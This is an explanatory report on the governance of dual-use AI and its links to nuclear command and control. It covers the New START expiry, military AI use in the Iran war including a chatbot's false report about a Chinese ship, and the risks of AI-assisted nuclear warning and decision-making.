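# Governance of dual-use military and commercial AI and its links to nuclear policy

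## What are dual-use AI and nuclear command and control, and how do they connect?

Dual-use AI means AI models, chips and software that serve both civilian and military purposes. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures a state uses to warn, direct and restrain its nuclear forces. Governments built NC3 for their own use over about seventy years, mostly in secret, while private companies built most of today's AI far more recently and sell it to the public. The two now overlap because armed forces buy models that banks and hospitals also use, and because the United States is replacing old nuclear command equipment with digital systems that could incorporate AI.

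### Dual-use AI

Dual-use goods are much older than AI. A precise machine tool can cut turbine blades for an airliner or parts for a missile. Carbon fibre is used in bicycles and in the rotors of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. These goods are easier to regulate because they are physical objects. They are made in factories and shipped to buyers, and an inspector who finds one somewhere it shouldn't be has a fair chance of working out what it is being used for.

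A general-purpose AI model's abilities are stored in a file of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and a copy of the file works as well as the original. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Others keep them secret and sell access over the internet, which gives them some control over who their customers are, though they can lose that control if the file is stolen. Training and running a model require compute (computing power) from specialised chips. These chips are physical goods, and governments have found them easier to control than the models.

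Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in who owns them. States ran the early nuclear weapons programmes and could classify what their scientists learned, whereas private firms develop most frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), largely for a civilian market. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), an editorial in the journal *Arms Control Today*, describes companies and governments as both caught up in a competition to build such systems.

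An AI model's military use can look just like its office use, which is probably its most awkward property for regulators. A large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and produces text, plans or code in response to instructions, can summarise a week of sales reports. Intelligence staff can use the same model to summarise a week of intercepted messages. The software is identical and the request nearly so, but the data and the decision that the summary informs are different.

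As of late 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Kimball quotes leading technologists who warned in July that they "could be close to automating AI research". He also notes that AI systems are well known for sounding confident when they are wrong.

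### How nuclear command and control works

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes NC3 as whatever allows the president to make informed and executable nuclear decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Successive administrations added them piece by piece, and Cortino and Murphy note that the result is commonly called a "patchwork".

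The account below describes the American system because other nuclear powers publish much less and the term's meaning varies between countries. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that in China the term refers mainly to the software and applications of command-and-control systems.

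The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, lists five functions of nuclear command and control: situation monitoring (also called situational awareness), planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. Handling a single warning involves most of these functions.

**Situational awareness.** If a missile is launched from a silo on another continent, infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines within minutes. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track it as it coasts through space. Staff and software compare these reports with one another and with other intelligence, and officers call the sensor sites to confirm them. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, then judges whether an attack on North America is in progress.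 The procedure uses two independent sources that rely on different physics, usually infrared and radar, so that whatever causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other.

**Planning.** Military planners did most of their work long before the warning. They chose targets, assessed how much force each could withstand, matched weapons to them and combined the results into options. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, explains that U.S. Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, can also adapt options during a crisis.

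**Decision-making.** The warning moves up through a series of scripted conference calls. The early calls assess the sensor data, later ones coordinate a response, and a final one oversees the transmission of orders. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for some submarine-launched missiles. The calls have to fit within that time. Only the president can authorise nuclear use. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase with the plans and secure communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes from a card and picks an option.

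In **force direction**, the command centre in the Pentagon turns the decision into a short encrypted order called an Emergency Action Message. The order goes out over several paths at once, including satellites, ordinary radio and very-low-frequency signals, which aircraft send from long trailing antennas and which can reach submarines under water. Launch crews check the order against sealed codes that they already hold, and two people must independently confirm it and act. Electronic locks on most of the weapons add another barrier. Missiles cannot be recalled after launch, though bombers can still turn back.

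**Force management** is the assignment, training, deployment and maintenance that keep crews and weapons ready day to day. It has no single place in the sequence.

Cortino and Murphy caution that this tidy order would blur in a real crisis, when leaders and operators would be short of time and reconciling conflicting inputs. They also describe the "always/never" rule that governs the whole system. Forces must always be able to carry out a presidential order, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order. These two requirements are in tension. A faster path from sensor to crew helps with "always" but can hurt "never", because some of the delay is deliberate. Hays points out that engineers designed the electronic locks partly to slow the process and leave time for a last human check.

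Much of this equipment is old, as NC3 last received a major upgrade in the 1980s. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion sustaining and modernising it from 2025 through 2034. Analogue parts have limited NC3's exposure to some modern kinds of cyberattack. Their digital replacements will be faster and easier to connect, but also easier to attack in new ways. Decisions about where AI belongs in the system will come up one programme at a time as the money is spent.

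### Posture, second strike and stability

A state's nuclear posture is how it deploys its nuclear forces, how ready it keeps them and when it says it might use them. One element, how long a leader can wait before answering an attack, bears directly on AI. Under launch on warning, a state may retaliate after it detects an attack but before the first warhead lands. Hays distinguishes this from launching after the first detonations, which he calls launch under attack, and from riding out the whole strike before responding. Not all writers use these labels the same way. US plans contain elements of all three, and Washington deliberately leaves adversaries unsure which it would choose.

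Waiting is safe only for a state with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines provide most of this capability for the United States because they are the hardest part of its nuclear force to find. They are also hard to communicate with, and a submarine that survives an attack but never receives an order will not retaliate. A second strike therefore depends about as much on surviving communications as on surviving missiles.

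Su and colleagues define strategic stability as a condition in which states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up their nuclear forces (arms race stability). AI could disturb either kind of stability even if no one hands a launch decision to a machine. A government that comes to doubt its second-strike capability may add missiles or shift towards launch on warning. That shift leaves its leaders minutes to judge a warning, which makes faster machine analysis more attractive.

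### The expiry of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers, deployed or not. According to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, it also provided for 18 on-site inspections and two data exchanges a year, as well as notifications of launches. The broadcaster RFE/RL estimates that the two countries own roughly 90 percent of the world's nuclear warheads. The world total is about 12,000, down from 70,000 in the mid-1980s, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks.

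The expiry left strategic nuclear weapons without treaty limits for the first time since 1972. The two sides had mostly stopped sharing information before then. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia suspended its participation in early 2023 and halted its data exchanges and notifications, and the United States responded in kind. After that, each side monitored the other mainly with its own satellites and other intelligence. This was enough for the State Department to judge that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit during much of 2024 and may have slightly exceeded it for a time.

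The United States and Russia could both deploy more warheads without building new ones, because both hold warheads in reserve and have missiles with room for more. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the two deployed arsenals could nearly double if both sides loaded everything they have, though it thinks this is highly unlikely. Liang (2026) reported in March, in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, that Russia has said it will keep to the old limits for as long as the United States does. The United States never formally accepted that offer. It wants a new agreement that includes China and covers more types of Russian weapons, but China has declined to join disarmament talks at this stage.

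The presidents of the three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the promise useful but "woefully insufficient", and notes that the five recognised nuclear powers have held a similar formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

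The loss matters for AI because planners who no longer receive data from the other side rely more on worst-case assumptions and on their own surveillance data, which AI is good at sifting. The Federation expects both countries to put more money into AI, cyber capabilities and missile defence.

### Four links between the subjects

The link that draws most attention is the use of AI inside NC3. Su and colleagues find that discussion centres on strategic warning, targeting, and decision support, meaning software that gathers, ranks or interprets information, or suggests options, for a human who decides. Automation in this field is not new. American satellites recognised missile plumes automatically in the 1970s, and a partly automated Soviet system produced a false alarm in 1983. General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that AI would speed up human decisions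 and that a human would stay "in the loop" for all actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Having a human in the loop generally means that a system cannot act until a person approves the action. This would not prevent software from influencing the decisions people make. In the sequence above, it could filter the sensor reports before the NORAD commander sees them, or draft the options before the president does, and a person would still make every decision. Kimball worries that leaders under pressure would choose from options generated by an algorithm.

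AI can threaten nuclear forces even when it is used only in conventional ones. Better analysis of satellite images or underwater sound might help an adversary find mobile missiles and submarines, and drones or cyberattacks might disable radars and command posts. Su and colleagues stress that states without nuclear weapons can also use such tools, and that nuclear-armed states have begun to write the threat into their doctrines. Kimball cites India's attack on nuclear-related infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan. He does not show that AI guided the attack, so it is stronger evidence that states will hit such targets than that AI makes them do so.

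Shared equipment makes this worse. Hays notes that the American communications satellites certified to carry nuclear orders mostly carry conventional traffic, so an enemy who attacked them to win a conventional battle would also cut a nuclear link. A ban on AI in launch decisions would not change any of this.

Commercial suppliers are another, less visible connection. NC3 already runs partly over commercial satellites and telephone lines, and the Pentagon wants to use more commercial systems in future upgrades. It is also building Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a network that uses AI to combine data from every branch of the conventional forces. Hays considers the network's core tools directly relevant to nuclear modernisation. A model or data service that a firm developed for offices could therefore reach nuclear command through a conventional programme, even if nobody planned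 it.

The obstacle for now is certification, the Pentagon's process for establishing that a nuclear command system does exactly what it should, even under attack. Certification suits a closed system that changes slowly. Hays reports that the military is deploying networks of many smaller satellites, some of them commercial, faster than anyone can work out how to certify them or how much weight to give their uncertified data in a warning. AI software that its vendor revises every few months would presumably be even harder to certify.

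Finally, people who want international rules for AI often look to nuclear institutions as precedents: the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, the inspectors who check civilian reactors, the hotlines, and the arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow. New START shows both the appeal of the comparison and a weakness in it. The treaty relied on counting large objects. Verification, or checking that the other parties comply, could continue to some extent after the inspections and data exchanges stopped, because satellites can see silos and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists now proposes agreements that rely on such remote monitoring alone. But a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show which model is running inside or who else has a copy of it.

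## Where do militaries already use AI, and how close is it to nuclear decisions?

Armed forces widely use AI to analyse intelligence, pick conventional targets and do office work. They seem to use it much less in the systems that control nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that nuclear uses of AI in the Pentagon were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They thought nuclear work was still progressing, for example in the cyber defence of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

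That judgement concerns the department's priorities, but AI can also reach nuclear work without being a priority there. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, aims to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading American models at every level of classification. Some of those staff presumably work on nuclear forces and could use the same chatbots as their colleagues.

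### AI in the Iran war

Outsiders have had their best view so far of AI in a large military campaign from the war that the United States launched against Iran in late February 2026. The main targeting software in that war was the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. Its predecessor, Project Maven, began in 2017 with a much narrower aim. The journalist Katrina Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that the project's first chief chose computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to demonstrate what future wars would look like.

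According to Defense One (2026), Maven now finds potential targets by cross-referencing public information with classified sources, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases. It then matches munitions to those targets and assesses the damage after a strike.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time. Many of the targets may therefore have come from other sources, such as prewar plans. But Craig Jones, a Newcastle University lecturer who studies military lawyers, told Fortune (2026) that an operation of that speed and size would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI.

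The campaign also involved commercial language models. According to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026), US forces used Anthropic's tools in the attack within hours after President Trump announced that the government would stop using them. In remarks quoted in GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said "a variety of advanced AI tools" sifted vast amounts of data in seconds. It is much harder to establish how far any model's output influenced a particular strike.

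In the worst known error of the campaign, a US strike on the first day hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had produced the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing who held humans responsible.

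Someone failed to update a record, but the software may also have contributed, because turning records into coordinates at this rate leaves people less time to notice errors. Keating (2026) reports in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that Palantir has since upgraded Maven to re-review the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added, in comments relayed by The Decoder, that targeting had withered as a profession over two decades of counterterrorism. An independent investigation began in March, but its results were still unpublished in July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

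### The false report about a Chinese ship

A second error was more closely related to nuclear weapons. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN on 18 September that a false intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

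*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes a near-intercept that began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence relating to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it on. Commanders treated it like any other report. Military aircraft took off and armed personnel prepared to board the ship.

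The operation stopped only when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the chatbot's mistake. Nobody boarded the ship, and it continued on its voyage. CNN could not establish what it was carrying. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

Keating calls the episode a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. The term fits the analyst better than the commanders, who may not have known that a machine had produced the finding. They trusted the format, which normally indicates that a trained person has weighed the sources. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always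 neglected to explain where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

The error may have been caught by luck. Keating points out that the public does not know how it came to light, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* cites CNN's sources as saying that similar errors had happened before and that the services have no joint guidelines for catching them. No check like the two-sensor rule in missile warning seems to have applied to the ship, although the mistake could have led to a clash between two nuclear powers.

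### Warning, decision support and targeting

In the three areas of NC3 where AI is most discussed, the public evidence consists mostly of experiments and proposals.

**Strategic warning** has the longest history of automation. Hays traces it to SAGE, a 1950s air defence network whose computers processed radar data and guided interceptors. The ballistic missile warning radars that followed used automatic signal processing to pick out possible launches from cluttered returns. Engineers wrote the rules for these systems, whereas machine learning derives its rules from examples, which makes its mistakes harder to predict. The military is exploring whether AI could combine data from different sensors and distinguish real threats from space debris or reflected sunlight. The Missile Defense Agency has also experimented with algorithms that distinguish missile trajectories in cluttered conditions.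 *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was still looking for AI that could do this in September 2026. That work is for missile defence, which shares some sensors with nuclear warning, so a tool that worked well in one could plausibly move to the other.

**Decision support** is further from use. Hays describes tools that would model how a crisis might escalate, simulate an adversary's reaction to each American move and point out options that staff had missed, like a wargame run in near real time. Nobody has shown publicly that such a tool exists for nuclear decisions. The closest working examples are conventional, such as the Air Force experiments described in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026), in which AI systems offered thousands of solutions to battle management problems. Testers can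 score those solutions against exercises and real air operations. A nuclear version would be much harder to test, because there has never been a nuclear exchange to compare its predictions with.

In **adaptive targeting**, Strategic Command adjusts nuclear strike plans during a crisis, for example to prepare a limited response that no existing plan contains. Hays suggests that AI could speed up damage assessment after an attack and estimate which forces had survived, which planners would need to know before revising a plan. Maven already does several similar tasks for conventional strikes, including matching weapons to targets. Extending AI from conventional to nuclear targeting may therefore require fairly little technical work, and the larger barriers are certification and policy.

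Hays finds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). General Cotton's 2025 testimony to Congress supports that reading. He said Strategic Command still needed data scientists with AI expertise, and he described adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture as a gap to bridge.

More is happening with AI in work that supports nuclear weapons, such as maintenance. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* reported that the service wants a single AI interface for the 60 disconnected systems that now hold maintenance data on its Minuteman III missiles. Some of the missiles may have to serve for 80 years. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey by Saalman (2026) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI),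 notes that the US national laboratories, which design and maintain nuclear warheads, use OpenAI models. An error in such work could still matter, for instance if software missed a fault in a missile, but it would not give a president a false warning of an attack.

### Modernising US NC3 and joining it to the conventional network

The NC3 modernisation includes work on the E-4B, a converted airliner from which leaders could command nuclear forces if an attack destroyed the command centres on the ground. *Joint Venture to Continue Modernization of USAF E-4B* (Bennet, 2026) reports a contract worth up to $984 million for work on the aircraft through June 2037. The contract went to a joint venture of three small businesses that has provided communications services for the fleet since 2017. Nothing in the award indicates that the work involves AI.

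The commander of Strategic Command leads the NC3 enterprise, but Hays notes that several other organisations still hold too many of the responsibilities. No single office therefore controls how each new component uses AI.

The most concrete plan that could bring AI closer to nuclear command is the Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) strategy. The combined network described in the previous section extends this strategy to allies. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that JADC2 has three parts, "sense, make sense, and act", and that AI belongs mainly in the second, where it organises and analyses incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. The fourth of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

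"Integrate" could describe several arrangements that carry very different risks. A shared communications link would let nuclear orders travel over more routes and might make the system more robust without involving AI in any judgement. Sharing sensor data would be a bigger step, because an AI tool in the conventional network might already have filtered or labelled the data before nuclear staff saw it. Sharing the analysis software itself would be the biggest step.

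The network is also unfinished. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its investments in the combined network and measure progress. Hays adds that the Air Force's contribution, the Advanced Battle Management System, uses AI but has no formal role in nuclear operations. The connection is official policy, but there is little public evidence that AI output already reaches nuclear command through it.

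### What other nuclear powers have disclosed

China describes its nuclear forces mostly in terms of principles. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control mentions capabilities in early warning, command and control, and rapid response, but gives little detail. Saalman therefore relies largely on secondary sources, including a 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre. According to that report, nuclear authority rests with the top military leadership in Beijing, and orders would probably go straight to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns. The report also describes a growing network of radars and early warning satellites, whose data would go to joint theatre command posts for analysis.

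Saalman expects AI to help China's missile force sort that data, but this is an inference from what AI does well. Her evidence on particular weapons comes largely from technical journals, the media and industry. It links AI to guidance in the DF-26, a missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and to situational awareness in radars and bombers. Some Chinese scholars worry about escalation and weaker deterrence, while a 2018 paper from Tsinghua University suggested that better reconnaissance could give leaders more reliable information when they distrust each other. China and the United States agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but China has not made clear what it means by human control.

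The best-known example of automation in nuclear command is Russia's Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. This Soviet system went on duty in 1985 to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how Perimeter worked. The high command would activate it in a crisis. The system would then check whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and whether contact with the leadership had broken down. If both had happened, a small crew in a deep bunker would gain the authority to launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

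Perimeter was semi-automatic because its crew still had to act. Soviet designers considered a version without people, but the leadership did not adopt it. Perimeter relied on a few fixed conditions, so it did not need AI in the modern sense. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still on duty, and outsiders do not know whether Russia has added machine learning since. Russia is also developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead over very long distances, which would have to navigate with little or no human contact.

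Britain uses written instructions to address the problem Perimeter was built to solve. Hays mentions the "letters of last resort", in which the prime minister tells the captains of the country's missile submarines what to do if all communications are lost. In 2022, the Ministry of Defence stated that Britain would keep human political control of its nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. That wording does not rule out using AI for anything short of the political decision. The same year, France joined Britain and the United States in a similar commitment to human control. Neither Britain nor France has published a detailed account of AI tools in its nuclear command system.

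India's official statements on military AI deal mainly with border security and conventional warfare. In 2018, a defence ministry task force listed nuclear warfare among the areas for AI but gave no specifics. Saalman finds signs of AI in the manufacture of Indian nuclear-capable missiles, including the Agni series, but this is factory software with no role in launch decisions. She also notes that references to nuclear disarmament in some of India's AI initiatives are disappearing from online sources.

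Pakistan has disclosed no use of AI in its nuclear forces, but it has spoken publicly about India's weapons. In September 2025, its defence minister told the UN Security Council that the fighting with India that year was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another. Outsiders have little evidence with which to test this claim, and India's official releases do not discuss the nuclear aspects of such weapons.

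### What secrecy hides

This uneven record makes comparisons between countries risky. The United States publishes far more than the others, so open sources will tend to show more American AI whether or not more exists. Even the American record has gaps. Saalman notes that the Trump administration published no nuclear posture review in 2025, which makes it hard to tell whether the 2022 review's policy on human control still fully applies.

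The contracts, budget lines and speeches that outsiders can see do not show how a warning centre has configured its software. A radar described as "AI-enabled" in a trade journal may use a neural network to classify targets or a much older kind of signal processing. The promise to keep a human in control is just as hard to check, because outsiders cannot tell whether officers are working from a summary written by a language model.

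Errors are hidden too. The public learned of the ship incident months later, and only because four people talked to reporters. A similar mistake inside NC3 would be more highly classified, and fewer people could leak it. The lack of known AI failures in nuclear command is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred.

Governments themselves may not know the full extent of their AI use. Schuler cites CNN's finding that AI adoption across the US military and intelligence community is decentralised. Different organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. A nuclear commander who receives an intelligence report from another agency may have no reliable way to tell whether a chatbot wrote it.

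## How could AI make nuclear war more or less likely?

AI used in nuclear command could affect the chance of nuclear war by giving leaders better or worse warnings and advice. AI could also help an attacker find the weapons that a state relies on for retaliation, and improve the conventional and cyber weapons that can damage nuclear forces. Su and colleagues organise their risk analysis for SIPRI around these three areas. Problems in one area can spread to another.

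Nobody can yet measure how AI affects the likelihood of nuclear war. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that AI has entered the nuclear domain too recently for an empirical assessment, so the alarming and the reassuring arguments both rest largely on assumptions. The best evidence comes from Cold War accidents, which involved much simpler computers.

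### False alarms

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow where officers checked reports from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. According to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with the West were tense. The satellite system signalled that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov decided the alarm was false and reported a malfunction.

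*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains what had probably happened. The satellite on duty was about 32,000 kilometres up and viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun lined up with the satellite and a missile base in Montana. High clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors, which registered it as the heat of rocket engines.

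Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. He based that judgement on his understanding of American strategy, which the sensors could not supply.

Horowitz probably overstates the danger in writing that nuclear war "could easily have resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. At least three levels of command stood between Petrov's bunker and a decision to launch, and Soviet plans did not allow a launch on a satellite alarm alone. The General Staff might have issued a preliminary command to ready the forces, but missiles would have flown only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The same alarm would have been much more dangerous in a state that launched on warning.

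Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief in light of new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real. It needs the chance of an attack before the alarm (the prior, *p*), the share of real attacks that the system detects (*d*), and the share of quiet checks in which it gives a false alarm (*f*):

chance that the alarm is real = (*p* × *d*) ÷ [(*p* × *d*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

Suppose the chance of an attack at any one check is 1 in 10 million, and a warning system detects 99.9 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm once in a million quiet checks. In 10 billion checks, there would be about 1,000 attacks. The system would detect about 999 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 9 percent of its alarms would be real, even though it hardly ever makes a mistake.

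| Situation | Chance of attack per check | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm period | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | about 9% |
| Calm period, better detector | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | about 50% |
| Crisis, original detector | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | about 91% |

These numbers are illustrative. At one check a minute, the calm-period prior implies a roughly 5 percent chance of attack per year, which is probably too high for an ordinary year. If the prior were ten times lower, only about 1 percent of alarms would be real.

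The crisis row is the most worrying because the same alarm is now far more persuasive, even though the detector is no better and clouds can trigger false alarms just as easily. Leaders would be right to take the alarm more seriously if an attack really had become a hundred times more likely. But if they only feared that it had, using the formula would make them too confident that the alarm was real. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* adds that these probabilities may rest on so little evidence that the estimates are highly uncertain.

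American warning procedures once had a similar property. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in the *Appendix and Supplement* to their model of inadvertent nuclear war, cite the analyst Bruce Blair's finding that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so a single faulty sensor could trigger such a warning. NORAD also worried about sabotage, and in a nuclear crisis it would have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

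AI could therefore contribute to a false warning without affecting any sensor. A report that an adversary was preparing to strike, if it were as wrong as the chatbot's account of the Chinese ship, could make warning officers consider an attack more likely even before they see sensor data.

### What better warning could offer

False alarms were routine during the Cold War. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports 1,152 moderately serious ones, nearly three a week, and staff had to assess each one before ruling it out. Software that rejected more of them early would be valuable. In *Out of the Loop Again*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note that AI might reduce missed attacks as well as false alarms.

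*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile. Other tools could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect failing sensors. Detecting sensor failures seems especially promising, because equipment fails often enough for engineers to collect real examples.

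In the worked example, a tenfold cut in false alarms raises the chance that an alarm is real from 9 to 50 percent. But it is hard to verify that the rate has fallen that far. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system gives a false alarm in fewer than 1 in 10 million checks, engineers would need about 30 million consecutive checks without one, which would take 57 years at one check a minute.

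Simulations run much faster, but they contain only what their designers thought to include. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train attack-detection software on simulated data, because no large dataset of nuclear attacks exists. A simulation written before 1983 would probably have left out sunlight reflecting off clouds at the equinox. Forden and colleagues note that Russia later modified its early-warning system to filter out such events and built up a large record of natural phenomena, but that record came from operating the system.

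Combining data from several sensors is one of AI's main attractions, but it could also remove a safeguard. If two detectors fail independently and each gives a false alarm once in a million checks, both will give one on the same check only once in a trillion. But if a single model interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, one flaw in the model could make both look like an attack.

### Less time to decide

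Su and colleagues describe a common argument that AI could give leaders more time, because it can process sensor data much faster than staff can. How much this helps depends on where the missile comes from. Barrett and colleagues use older estimates of the time left for an informed decision. For missiles from the other country's territory, the best guesses are that an American president would have roughly 15 to 20 minutes, depending on launch policy, and a Russian leader would have 11 to 16. For missiles from a nearby submarine, the president would have between zero and about three minutes, and the Russian leader would have effectively none.

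Faster analysis could add a few minutes to the longer decision times, which might be very valuable, but it can do little to extend the shortest ones. It also can't make a missile rise above a radar's horizon any sooner, so a leader who wants that second sensor to confirm an attack still has to wait.

Forden and colleagues explain that ground radars gave Soviet leaders as much as 15 minutes' warning, and that Moscow added the satellites in use in 1983 to extend this to perhaps 30. It rushed them into service with flaws, which created a new source of false alarms. AI that reports an attack earlier, on weaker evidence, could likewise give leaders more time but also more false alarms.

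Hypersonic weapons may also take away the time that faster analysis saves. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre through the atmosphere using what it calls AI-enabled guidance, could cut the time leaders have to decide from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. These weapons can avoid sensors until they are closer to the target, though they are not much faster than ordinary long-range missiles. The estimate may be too pessimistic for a country with good satellites, whose infrared sensors can detect the heat of the rocket that boosts the glider. Radar confirmation would still come later, so leaders would have to choose between waiting for it and relying on one kind of sensor.

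Nuclear rivals that are close together have less time to assess an attack, which can increase the pressure to use AI. During the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, Indian BrahMos cruise missiles struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. They think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to speed up its response with AI. Software might identify the type of missile in that time, but the sensors tracking it can't normally show which warhead it carries. The software would have to infer the warhead type from context, and no political leader could review that guess before impact.

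### Automation bias and menus of options

Automation bias affected American warning crews long before modern AI. On 3 June 1980, a display at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what followed.

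About two minutes after the first display, the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft with orders to start their engines. No satellite or radar had detected an attack, and officers could see some of that sensor data. NORAD soon reported that it saw no sign of an attack. The command centres still escalated to a threat assessment conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes. Three days later the fault recurred, and the bomber crews ran to their aircraft again.

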